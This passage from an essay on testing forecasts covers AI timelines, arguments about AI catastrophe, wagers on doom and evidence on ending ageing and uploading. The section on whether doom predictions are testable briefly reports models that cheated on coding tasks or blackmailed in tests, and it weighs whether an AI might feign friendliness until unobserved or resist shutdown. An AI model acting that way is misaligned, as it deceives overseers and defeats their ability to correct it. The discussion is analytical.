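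The group's forecasts moved both later and earlier. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo now expected the key developments "around 2030". By April he had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the whole group concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. The group meant AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

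The main reason was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8), five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a factor that high by November.

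They had published that probability, so anyone can see how wrong their model was. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. The new forecast is fragile too, because METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, the same calculation gives AI a contribution of only about 1.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting and complains that they should have changed their minds months earlier.

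### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR also produces one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. AI generally succeeds less often at longer tasks. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50 per cent time horizon. An 80 per cent horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works.

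The April update estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, or growing six- to eightfold each year. To keep up with *AI 2027*, the 80 per cent horizon for coding had to reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026.

An AI's time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer for software tasks with easily checked results than for METR's own tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. Horizons for typical internal work at AI companies are two or three times shorter than for METR's tasks. An AI with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore manage 200-hour software tasks if the results are easy to check, but only four-hour tasks in typical internal work.

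Nobody knows what horizon would let AI replace programmers, either. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon would be enough. In August they began to rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue. These measures are closer to what matters, but programmers may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment with AI tools from early 2025, experienced developers took longer when allowed to use AI.

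### What forecasters said would change their minds

Surveys with firm deadlines show what informed people expected. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, describes a survey that asked people to predict AI progress during 2025. Respondents expected the best score on the SWE-bench Verified test to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, and it reached 81. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about a factor of two. Because these errors were in opposite directions, a simple correction for hype would not have fixed both.

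The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly industry review, has a longer record. It graded 69 of its own forecasts, each for the following twelve months, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate was 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for partial hits. That is respectable for specific predictions, but the forecasts didn't include probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters were overconfident.

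OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, it reported that in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those involving writing code to serve models to users.

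This is fast progress, but a researcher has to combine many such tasks. If a project needed ten in a row, an AI with a 46 per cent success rate on each would complete them all about once in 2,400 attempts. An AI with a 95 per cent success rate would do so 60 per cent of the time. Real agents can notice mistakes and try again, so their success rates would be higher. OpenAI should say before 2028 how long a project its automated researcher must complete, and let outsiders judge whether it has done so. In September OpenAI judged its own work, as Kurzweil did, when it announced that it had met its earlier goal of an "automated research intern".

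Individual forecasters have also changed their predictions. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In a 2025 essay, Patel had given even odds that AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. He may be right to change his mind, but neither milestone is about mathematics, so readers could not have known from them that progress in that field would change his forecast.

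Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, still expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel hosted that month, he gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The 20 per cent forecast is easy to score against a rival's. If a rival says 60 per cent and the explosion happens before 2029, Erdil's squared error is 0.64 and the rival's is 0.16. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.04 and 0.36.

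Years ago, two of Erdil's co-founders, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, bet that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur by the end of 2025. Besides scores on AI benchmarks, the list included a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes. In a comment on the prediction-market question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them wrote that they would very probably lose because "my AI timelines were simply too long". People on both sides have therefore said in advance what would count against them, and have admitted to being wrong.

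### Whether predictions of catastrophe are testable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI trained by present methods will develop strange aims and, once it is powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is functionally unfalsifiable. They call the argument closer to theology than to science because it uses parables and long chains of reasoning about immensely powerful beings to predict the end of the world. Barnett and his colleagues have a stake in the dispute, since their company works on automating jobs, which their critics say endangers everyone.

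Barnett and colleagues want evidence from existing AI systems and don't demand to see a murderous superintelligence first. Yudkowsky and Soares offer such evidence in an online appendix, including models that cheated on coding tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and resemble human failings, so they don't suggest alien aims.

The essay also says the theory would "most naturally predict" that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely happens. If so, the theory does make a prediction about present systems, and the evidence counts against it. The more serious complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares discount this evidence. They say that training makes AI act friendly whatever its aims, so friendly behaviour reveals little about those aims.

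It can be reasonable, up to a point, to treat an AI's bad behaviour as strong evidence of alien aims and its good behaviour as weak evidence against them. If an AI with alien aims behaves well in 99 per cent of conversations and a friendly one in 99.9 per cent, one good conversation shifts the odds towards friendliness by less than 1 per cent, while one bad conversation shifts them tenfold towards alien aims. But a thousand independent good conversations would shift the odds several thousandfold towards friendliness. To resist that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares must argue that the conversations are not independent, because the same training shaped all of them, or that an AI would behave differently once it could get away with it. Both arguments are plausible, but anyone who relies on them should say what behaviour would count as evidence against alien aims.

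Defenders also reply that if optimists and pessimists make the same predictions about everything before the catastrophe, the optimists' theory is just as untestable during that time. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to accepting only empirical evidence. Governments do plan for events that nobody can test in full. No one has fought an all-out nuclear war, but scientists can measure how fires produce smoke and how smoke blocks sunlight. The theory of AI catastrophe needs similar measurements of its parts.

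Yudkowsky has made some testable predictions. In 2022 he and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected more gradual progress, published their probabilities that AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave less than 8 per cent and Yudkowsky more than 16. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about two to one. But the question was about how suddenly AI improves, so the result isn't evidence about whether a very capable AI would want to kill anyone.

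The central disagreement is over what people can learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think people must get alignment right on the first try, because a method that works on an AI too weak to resist may fail on one strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues expect people to learn from many intermediate systems that can resist control in some situations but not all. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. Both sides could now describe such a system and say how they expect it to behave.

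### Betting on the end of the world

A pessimist has no reason to take an ordinary bet on extinction, because they would not be alive to collect. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes Caplan's solution, which is for the optimist to pay first. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

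The terms are clear, but the bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes. Doubling $100 over 13 years is a return of about 5.5 per cent a year after inflation, and Caplan describes the deal as mainly a bet that interest rates will stay below that. For Yudkowsky it is a loan that he need not repay if the world ends. If he could safely earn 2 per cent above inflation, $200 in 2030 would be worth about $155 in 2017, and he would break even if he thought the chance of doom was about 35 per cent. At 5.5 per cent, he would break even if he thought there was no chance of doom. A person might also agree to the bet for publicity or to make a point.

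Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second bet on the same terms with Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe an inflation-adjusted $500 in 2030. Because less than four years remain, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at 19 per cent a year or more. At 2 per cent interest, the bet breaks even if the chance of doom is about 46 per cent, so it is better evidence that Colbourn means what he says.

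Caplan thinks people who expect doom should borrow heavily and enjoy their last years, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But someone who puts the chance of doom at 50 per cent would also see a 50 per cent chance of being left with enormous debts. They may also prefer to spend their time trying to prevent the disaster.

Financial markets are not much better. *Betting on AI risk* describes two common answers from people who fear AI. Some say they did act on their beliefs and got rich by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Others say markets cannot price an event nobody can foresee. Buying Nvidia was a good bet on AI becoming important, but it would have paid just as well if AI were harmless. Bets on intermediate questions, such as whether an AI will resist being switched off in a specified test, avoid these problems because whichever side wins can collect.

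### How much an early success supports a later claim

Passing one of the earlier tests on the ladder can raise the probability of a later one, but by no more than a fixed amount. If *E* is the early event and *L* the later one, then

*p*(*L* given *E*) ≤ *p*(*L*) ÷ *p*(*E*).

When people already expect a prediction to come true, its success should raise their estimates for later events only slightly. Suppose someone gives escape velocity by 2040 a 10 per cent chance and, like the Metaculus forecasters, gives Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning his bet. If he wins, their estimate for escape velocity can rise to at most 11.8 per cent. If they had given him only a 20 per cent chance, it could rise to 50 per cent. Both maximums assume that escape velocity by 2040 is impossible unless Kurzweil wins.

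A forecast can come true for reasons other than the ones the forecaster gave. AI Impacts records that Kurzweil supported his date for human-level AI partly with the claim that brain scanning was improving exponentially, which would let engineers model the brain and copy its methods. Today's chatbots came mainly from training large neural networks on text, without a detailed model of any brain. If Kurzweil wins the bet because of one of these chatbots, he will have been right about the date, but the result will offer little support for his claims about scanning, which uploading would depend on.

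Anyone who predicts that good chatbots will lead to automated researchers has to show that AI can handle long projects whose results are hard to check. Anyone who then predicts longer lives also has to show that better research will lead to treatments that work in old people.

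## Evidence on stopping ageing within a lifetime

Longevity escape velocity is a claim about death rates, which governments publish every year, so it is much easier to check than most promises of immortality.

Let *e*(*x*, *t*) be the average number of years left to people aged *x* in year *t*. Growing older lowers it, and better medicine raises it. A person stands still when the two changes cancel out, so that

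*e*(*x* + 1, *t* + 1) = *e*(*x*, *t*).

Escape velocity means that people's remaining years hold steady or increase in this way year after year.

### What a 65-year-old would need

In *United States Life Tables, 2024*, Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026) calculate that Americans aged 65 had 19.66 years left on average and those aged 66 had 18.91. Average remaining life therefore falls by about 0.75 years between 65 and 66. The fall is less than a full year because the average at 65 includes the 1.27 per cent who die before their next birthday, each of whom would otherwise have had about 18.9 more years. Excluding them raises the average by 0.0127 × 18.9, or about 0.24 years.

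For this person's remaining life expectancy to stay the same, the 2025 table would have to give 66-year-olds 19.66 years instead of 18.91, a gain of 0.75 years. The required gain falls with age, from 0.94 years for a 30-year-old to 0.47 for an 85-year-old, so a forecast of escape velocity should specify an age. Kurzweil's version, a gain of a full year for every year lived, is more than any of these people needs.

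The gains so far have been much smaller. The table combines the 2024 figures with earlier ones from the US National Center for Health Statistics' *Life expectancy at birth, age 65, and age 75*.

| Period | Years gained at age 65 | Gain per year | Share of the 0.75 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2000 | 3.7 | 0.07 | 10% |
| 2001–2010 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 18% |
| 2010–2019 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 7% |
| 2019–2024 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 3% |

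The last period includes the pandemic, so it understates the trend. But even in the best period, life expectancy at 65 rose by only about seven weeks for each year that passed. Some of that gain came from changes such as less smoking, so medicine contributed less than seven weeks.

### Why life expectancy at birth misleads

News reports usually give life expectancy at birth, which can rise by more than one year in a calendar year without anyone ageing more slowly. In the United States, it rose from 76.4 years in 2021 to 77.5 in 2022, as deaths from COVID-19 fell, and by 3.5 years in 1938. Both increases would meet Kurzweil's test for escape velocity if it were applied to these figures.

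The measure also gives great weight to deaths among the young. Preventing a baby's death adds about 79 years to one life, while preventing a 90-year-old's adds fewer than five. This source of gains is running out. If no American died before 65, life expectancy at birth would be 65 plus the 19.7 years expected at that age, or 84.7 years, only 5.7 more than in 2024. Any further gains would have to come from people living longer after 65. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*, a review of American data, found that gains at those ages were "quite slow and probably getting slower".

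### De Grey's version

The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, a prominent campaigner against ageing, defined escape velocity in terms of death rates. In the age range where most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) pointed out that if death rates at every age fell by 10 per cent a year, a person's risk would stay the same. His figure is close to those in the 2024 table, where the risk rises by about 8 per cent a year between 65 and 75 and by 11 per cent a year between 75 and 95. If the risk rose by the same percentage at every age, his definition would be equivalent to the one based on remaining years.

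Most old people would not live for centuries even if their yearly risk of death stopped rising. Suppose death rates began falling tomorrow, fast enough to keep a 65-year-old's yearly risk permanently at 1.27 per cent, when it would otherwise pass 20 per cent by the age of 95. Half of today's 65-year-olds would still die within 54 years, before reaching 120. For most of them to live for many centuries, treatments would have to bring their risk back down to a young adult's.

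### Not ageing and not dying

Even that would not make them immortal. Gefen reports that Kurzweil himself says people would still die from accidents, infections, disasters and violence. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year, about that of an American aged 26, the chance of surviving *n* more years would be 0.999^*n*. That chance falls to one-half after 693 years and to about 0.005 per cent after 10,000 years.

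Fight Aging!'s *Where Does the 5000 Year Life Span Figure Come From?* compares people who don't age to radioactive atoms, because a constant risk of death would give them a half-life. Someone who had already lived 693 years would have the same chance of living another 693 as anyone else. If their risk of death stayed at that of American ten-year-olds, the lowest in the article's table, the half-life would be about 7,000 years. But any constant risk, however small, makes death certain eventually.

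People would have a real chance of never dying only if their yearly risk of death kept falling fast enough for its total over all future years to be finite. If the risk began at 1 in 1,000 and fell by 1 per cent every year, the total would be 0.1, and about 90 per cent of people would never die. Nobody could confirm this, though, because the risk might stop falling at any time.

Falling death rates among the old are much easier to confirm. At 2024 rates, about 7,850 of every 100,000 Americans aged 85 die within a year. A 10 per cent fall would mean 785 fewer deaths, while chance typically changes the number by only about 85. Demographers could see such a fall in a single year's figures and could tell from several years' figures whether it lasted.

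### What de Grey promised

De Grey wants to repair, rather than merely slow, the damage that ageing does to cells and the molecules in and around them. He divides this damage into seven types and calls his plan Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). He argues that the first treatments would not have to be perfect. If they extended healthy life by 30 per cent, people would gain about 20 years, in which researchers could develop better treatments. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, Kurzweil reasons similarly that if nanotechnology in 2050 solves the problems of 100-year-olds, they will live to 150, and by 2100 science will have solved the problems of 150-year-olds.

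This argument is right that nobody has to cure ageing all at once, but every stage has to arrive in time. If each stage has an 80 per cent chance of arriving in time, the chance that ten in a row do so is only 11 per cent. Researchers would also have to deal with kinds of damage that nobody has yet lived long enough to suffer.

In 2004, de Grey gave a longer timeline in a scientific journal than he gave the BBC. In *Escape Velocity*, published in the journal in June, he wrote that effective treatments for people were probably "at least 25 years" away and that "it could certainly be 100 years". In December he told the BBC that his plan should be working in humans in 20 years, and added, "I think the first person to live to 1,000 might be 60 already" (The Kurzweil Library, *‘We will be able to live to 1,000’*, 2004).

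The BBC quoted the same sentence from de Grey in January 2011, according to Fight Aging!'s *The Thousand Year Life Span* (2011). Someone who was 60 at the time of the first interview was born in about 1944, and someone who was 60 at the time of the second was born in about 1950, so repeating the sentence postponed the claim by six years. De Grey told the magazine Muscle and Health that a similar claim about a 1,000-year-old was not "a ‘theory’ in the scientific sense" but a judgement about how hard the technology would be to develop. The claim could still be proved wrong long before anyone turned 1,000. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122, an age that someone born in 1944 would reach in 2066. If everyone born by 1944 has died by then, the 2004 version will have been wrong.

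In 2004 he also gave a high probability that, with funding of perhaps $100 million a year, researchers could within ten years treble the remaining life of mice that had already lived two-thirds of their normal span. This would make their whole lives about two-thirds longer. De Grey (2006), in *Modest and dramatic human life extension*, again suggested that mice might take as little as a decade and that people might follow "only a couple of decades" later, or about 2035. De Grey (2007), in *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, expected something equivalent to full control of ageing "within only a few decades".

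The Week's *Is it possible to live to 1,000?* quotes him as also giving a probability in 2011, a "50-50 chance" of decisive medical control over ageing within "the next 25 years or so". This forecast was more careful, but a 50% probability gets the same accuracy score whether or not the event happens.

### Kurzweil and the AI companies

Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, reports that Kurzweil wrote in his 2024 book that "by around 2030, the most diligent and informed people" will reach escape velocity. In interviews this year, Kurzweil has given 2032. Hopewell also reports that de Grey now sees about even odds of reaching it by the mid-to-late 2030s and that the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

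Leaders of AI companies have also made promises about disease and lifespan. In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He listed a "doubling of the human lifespan", to about 150, among the results. He thought this might let many people now alive reach escape velocity, but said there was no guarantee that biology would allow it. If powerful AI arrived in early 2027, as his company has predicted, the doubling would be due between about 2032 and 2037.

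Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". This differs from Amodei's claim. Hassabis's prediction covers ageing only if ageing counts as a disease, and a 90-year-old with no diagnosed disease can still be frail.

| Forecaster | Earlier date | Date given in 2026 | Change |
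|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | About 2011 | 2032 | 21 years later |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 2029 or "around 2030" | 2032 | 2–3 years later |
| De Grey, BBC, 2004 | Working in humans by 2024 | Even odds by about 2035–2039 | 11–15 years later |
| De Grey, 2011 | Even odds by about 2036 | Even odds by about 2035–2039 | Little or none |

To his credit, de Grey has barely changed his predicted date in fifteen years. He also made the prediction conditional on funding, so he had an explanation for the slow progress with mice before it happened. Lack of funding is a weaker explanation for future delays, because investors put about $8.5 billion into longevity in 2024, according to industry estimates cited by Hopewell. That is about 85 times the annual funding de Grey asked for, although most of it went to projects other than his.

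Kurzweil's recent delay of his predicted date from 2029 to 2032 is harder to explain. The simulated trials he relies on are a reason to expect faster progress, but they don't explain the later date.

### What demographers have found

In 1990, S. Jay Olshansky, who studies life expectancy at the University of Illinois Chicago, forecast that average life expectancy was highly unlikely to exceed 85. He and three colleagues checked this forecast in a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, along with Hong Kong and the United States, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.

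They defined "radical life extension" as a gain in life expectancy at birth of 0.3 years per year, which is roughly the pace of the twentieth century and much slower than escape velocity. The longest-lived populations still fell short of it, gaining an average of six and a half years after 1990, according to UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. That is about 0.22 years per year. Progress slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. In Hong Kong, 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100. In the United States, the figures are 3.1 and 1.3 per cent.

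Each further gain in life expectancy also requires a larger cut in death rates. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the study, reports that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5 per cent cut in death rates from all causes, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3 per cent cut. A life expectancy of 110 would require doctors to cure or eliminate most of today's major causes of death.

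Olshansky told Scientific American that the data were "a definitive yes" for his 1990 forecast. He deserves credit for making a prediction and waiting 34 years to test it. But a life expectancy of 85 is not a fixed limit, since Asian Americans reached 85.8 years in 2024. Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and thinks treatments for ageing could raise life expectancy above it.

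*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) measures life expectancy by following people born in the same year instead of combining the death rates of a single calendar year. In the leading countries, people born in each year from 1900 to 1938 lived on average about 0.46 years longer than those born the year before. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The paper uses six forecasting methods on data from 23 rich countries to estimate how long people born from 1939 to 2000 will live. All six methods predicted slower gains, of between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, and none predicted an average lifespan of 100 for any birth year up to 2000.

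The researchers tested five of the methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans are already known. Some of the methods predicted lifespans that were too short, but the error was smaller than the slowdown they now forecast. The researchers then doubled the predicted improvement in death rates at every age, and the forecast gains in lifespan were still slower than before.

This study provides less evidence about ageing than its headline result suggests. In its Swiss example, 54 per cent of the slowdown came from children under five, whose death rates are already too low to fall much further. People over 60 accounted for only 5 per cent. Their contribution to the yearly gain fell from 0.11 years to 0.09, so progress among the old was already slow and has stayed that way.

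Other demographers are more hopeful. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) finds that life expectancy is still rising well in parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland. It also notes that many experts in the 1960s thought progress was nearly over, just before better prevention and treatment of heart disease raised life expectancy further.

### "No basis for such an assertion"

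Supporters of life extension accept most of these figures but dispute Olshansky's conclusion. De Grey agrees that people will gain little more than another decade without fundamental breakthroughs against ageing. But the title of Olshansky's paper calls radical life extension "implausible" this century, and de Grey says the paper gives "no basis for such an assertion". Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* adds that past gains came from treating the diseases of old age one at a time. Treatments aimed at ageing itself are not yet widely used in clinics.

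The reply is right that death rates from 1990 to 2019 cannot show the effects of a treatment that did not exist. They do show how large a change the treatment would have to make. Supporters also cannot extrapolate to escape velocity from gains of a few weeks a year, so their argument has to rest on evidence about the treatments.

Researchers could test a powerful treatment quickly. Suppose they gave it to 10,000 people aged 75 and gave a placebo to 10,000 others of the same age. At 2024 rates, about 276 people in the placebo group would die within a year. If the treatment made people biologically ten years younger, only about 127 of those who received it would die, a difference far too large to be chance. The objection that trials of ageing must take decades therefore applies much more to weak treatments than to strong ones. Researchers would still need longer to find delayed side effects,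 such as cancer. But there is good reason to doubt a claim that rejuvenation has arrived and can't be measured for thirty years.

### The biology in 2026

Silencing a single gene nearly doubles a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 essay in favour of life extension. The effects in mice are smaller. In 2025 researchers in Germany reported that combining two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, extended the animals' lifespan by about 30 per cent.

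Such percentages may not carry over to people. De Grey argued in 2004 that drugs which imitate a low-calorie diet would add about the same number of years to long-lived species as to short-lived ones, not the same proportion. A mouse lives for two or three years, so a 30 per cent increase is less than one year. He prefers repair for this reason, but his argument also means that longer life in mice is not enough to show that a treatment will do much for people.

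Cellular reprogramming comes closer to what he has in mind. Biologists can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one by switching on a few genes. In partial reprogramming, they switch the genes off early, hoping to make the cell younger without changing its type. In 2024 researchers at the company Rejuvenate Bio reported trying this on mice aged 124 weeks, which is very old for a mouse. Untreated mice lived about 9 more weeks and treated ones about 18.5.

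That more than doubled their remaining life, but it made their whole lives only about 7 per cent longer. Similarly, doubling a 95-year-old's remaining time would be remarkable, but would add only about three years. De Grey's milestone requires trebling remaining life with treatment that starts much earlier, when mice have far more life left.

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming. The trial tests whether the treatment is safe and helps people with glaucoma or a stroke-like injury of the optic nerve to see. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and easy for doctors to examine. Treating a whole body would be much harder. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), co-written by a cancer biologist, expresses doubt that anyone can reprogram cells throughout the body without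 serious side effects.

AI has already shortened the first stage of drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, and to design a drug, rentosertib, to act on it. The company went from the target to a candidate ready for further laboratory tests in about eighteen months. Human testing began in 2021, and by 2025 the company had published results from a twelve-week trial with 71 patients. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

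This is good evidence that AI can help to find drugs that work. It also shows why Kurzweil's timetable needs simulated trials. Even if designing a drug took no time, testing it in humans would still take years, so a treatment meant to change death rates by 2032 would probably have to be in trials already.

### The bet on a 150-year life

In 2000 Steven Austad, a biologist who studies ageing, bet Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. They each put $150 into a fund that would go to the winner's heirs in 2150, and later doubled their stakes. For Austad to win, the 150-year-old must also be of sound mind.

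Austad says that Olshansky's 2024 study "changes nothing" about the bet. Both men agreed from the start that nobody would live to 150 without a breakthrough in treating ageing, and they disagree only about whether it will come in time. Austad expects it by about the middle of this century. Their heirs may learn the result before 2150, because anyone who could still win the bet for Austad would have turned 123 by the end of 2123. If nobody has broken Calment's record by then, he will have lost.

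Reaching 150 is also a much weaker achievement than escape velocity. At 2024 American rates, about 3 per cent of people reach 99, and 31 per cent of those die within a year. If the annual risk of death stopped rising at 99, about one person in six billion would reach 150. About six billion people were alive in 2000, so Austad could win his bet with a single survivor, even if nearly everyone else still died by 110.

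### Results to look for by 2032

The diligent people Kurzweil has in mind already live longer than others. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* notes that in 2014 the richest 1 per cent of American men lived almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent. A low death rate among health enthusiasts would therefore be weak evidence that they had stopped ageing. A better test is whether their risk of death stops rising as they age. At 2024 rates, an American's risk of dying within the year rises by 36 per cent between the ages of 75 and 78. If Kurzweil named 20,000 diligent 75-year-olds in 2029, their deaths over the next few years would show whether they had avoided that rise.

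| What to measure | Evidence for the claims | Evidence against them |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at 65 in a large country, averaged over several years | Rises by about 0.75 years a year | Still rises by less than 0.2 |
| Yearly risk of death in a group that Kurzweil names in advance | Stays level as the group ages | Rises by about 10 per cent a year, as usual |
| Remaining life of mice treated at two-thirds of their normal lifespan | Two laboratories treble it | The best results are still far short of that |
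| Simulated drug trials published before the real ones | Predict benefits and side effects accurately | Miss important failures |
| Partial reprogramming in people | Works safely in several organs | Causes tumours or has no lasting benefit |

The first two rows directly test Kurzweil's 2032 forecast. If neither measure has changed much by the end of that year, he will have been wrong about the date, even if the mouse results are good. The other three rows matter more for de Grey and Amodei, who give later dates. Success with mice and simulated trials would make the late 2030s more believable, while failure in all three rows would leave very little time for treatments to reach people by then.

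If life expectancy at 65 rose by 0.3 or 0.4 years per year, the result would be harder to interpret. That is far below escape velocity but more than twice the rate in the best period since 1950, so Olshansky would have to explain it. The American life tables for 2032 will probably appear in 2034, since those for 2024 appeared in August 2026.

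## Whether survival by uploading could ever be confirmed

Advocates of uploading offer it to people whose bodies medicine cannot save. Experiments could settle whether a preserved brain keeps its owner's memories, whether anyone can scan and simulate a brain, and whether the copy behaves like the original. It is much less clear how an experiment could show that the copy is conscious, or that it is the person who died and not a new person with the same memories.

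### What a preserved brain keeps

Long-term memory seems to depend on the brain's structure more than on its continuous activity. During some operations, surgeons cool patients so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops. *Structural brain preservation* notes that this has no major effect on their long-term memory or personality. Nematode worms have also kept learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by the researcher who did the worm experiment, cautions that nobody has independently replicated the result, and that a worm has about 300 neurons and a person roughly 86 billion.

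The patients and the worms came back to life, but uploading a preserved brain would require reading memories from dead tissue, which nobody has done. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked neuroscientists whether this is possible even in principle. The 312 respondents were 33 people who had published research on how the brain stores memories and 279 people listed in the booklets of a computational neuroscience conference.

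The main questions concerned an animal whose brain technicians had preserved perfectly by fixing it with chemicals and then cooling it for storage.

| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Would the brain hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could someone use it, with activity recordings from other animals of the species, to build an emulation with the original's long-term memories? | 40% |
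| Could someone do so with recordings from the same animal, made before it died? | 62% |

Few respondents may hold the median view. Answers to the first question clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, so the median of 41 per cent falls between two groups. The second figure is only one point lower, which is odd because reproducing all of an animal's memories takes far more information than decoding one. Perhaps many respondents thought preservation would save either nearly everything or nearly nothing.

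About 70 per cent of respondents thought that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in their strengths. But only 46 per cent agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a complete static map of the brain, even one that included individual molecules, while 32 per cent disagreed.

Only 12 per cent of the memory researchers and 7 per cent of the conference group responded to the survey invitation, but it did not mention preserved brains, so enthusiasts had no special reason to reply. One co-author works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the subject. The assumption of perfect preservation matters more, because a dying person's brain usually deteriorates before anyone can preserve it. Doctors are less hopeful about the whole process. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the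 dying for future revival* reports that 28 per cent of those surveyed found it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47 per cent found it implausible.

An experiment would provide better evidence than any survey. Researchers could train a mouse to run a maze with ten left-or-right turns, preserve its brain, and give the brain to a team that did not know the route. The team would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the route correctly. A human volunteer could also memorise a random password and tell nobody. If a team later read the password from the volunteer's preserved brain, that memory must have survived.

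### Mapping a brain and making it run

In September 2026 researchers published a map of every neuron in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. The imaging took seven electron microscopes a year, and the map contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons. The next targets are young zebrafish and a small adult fish, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

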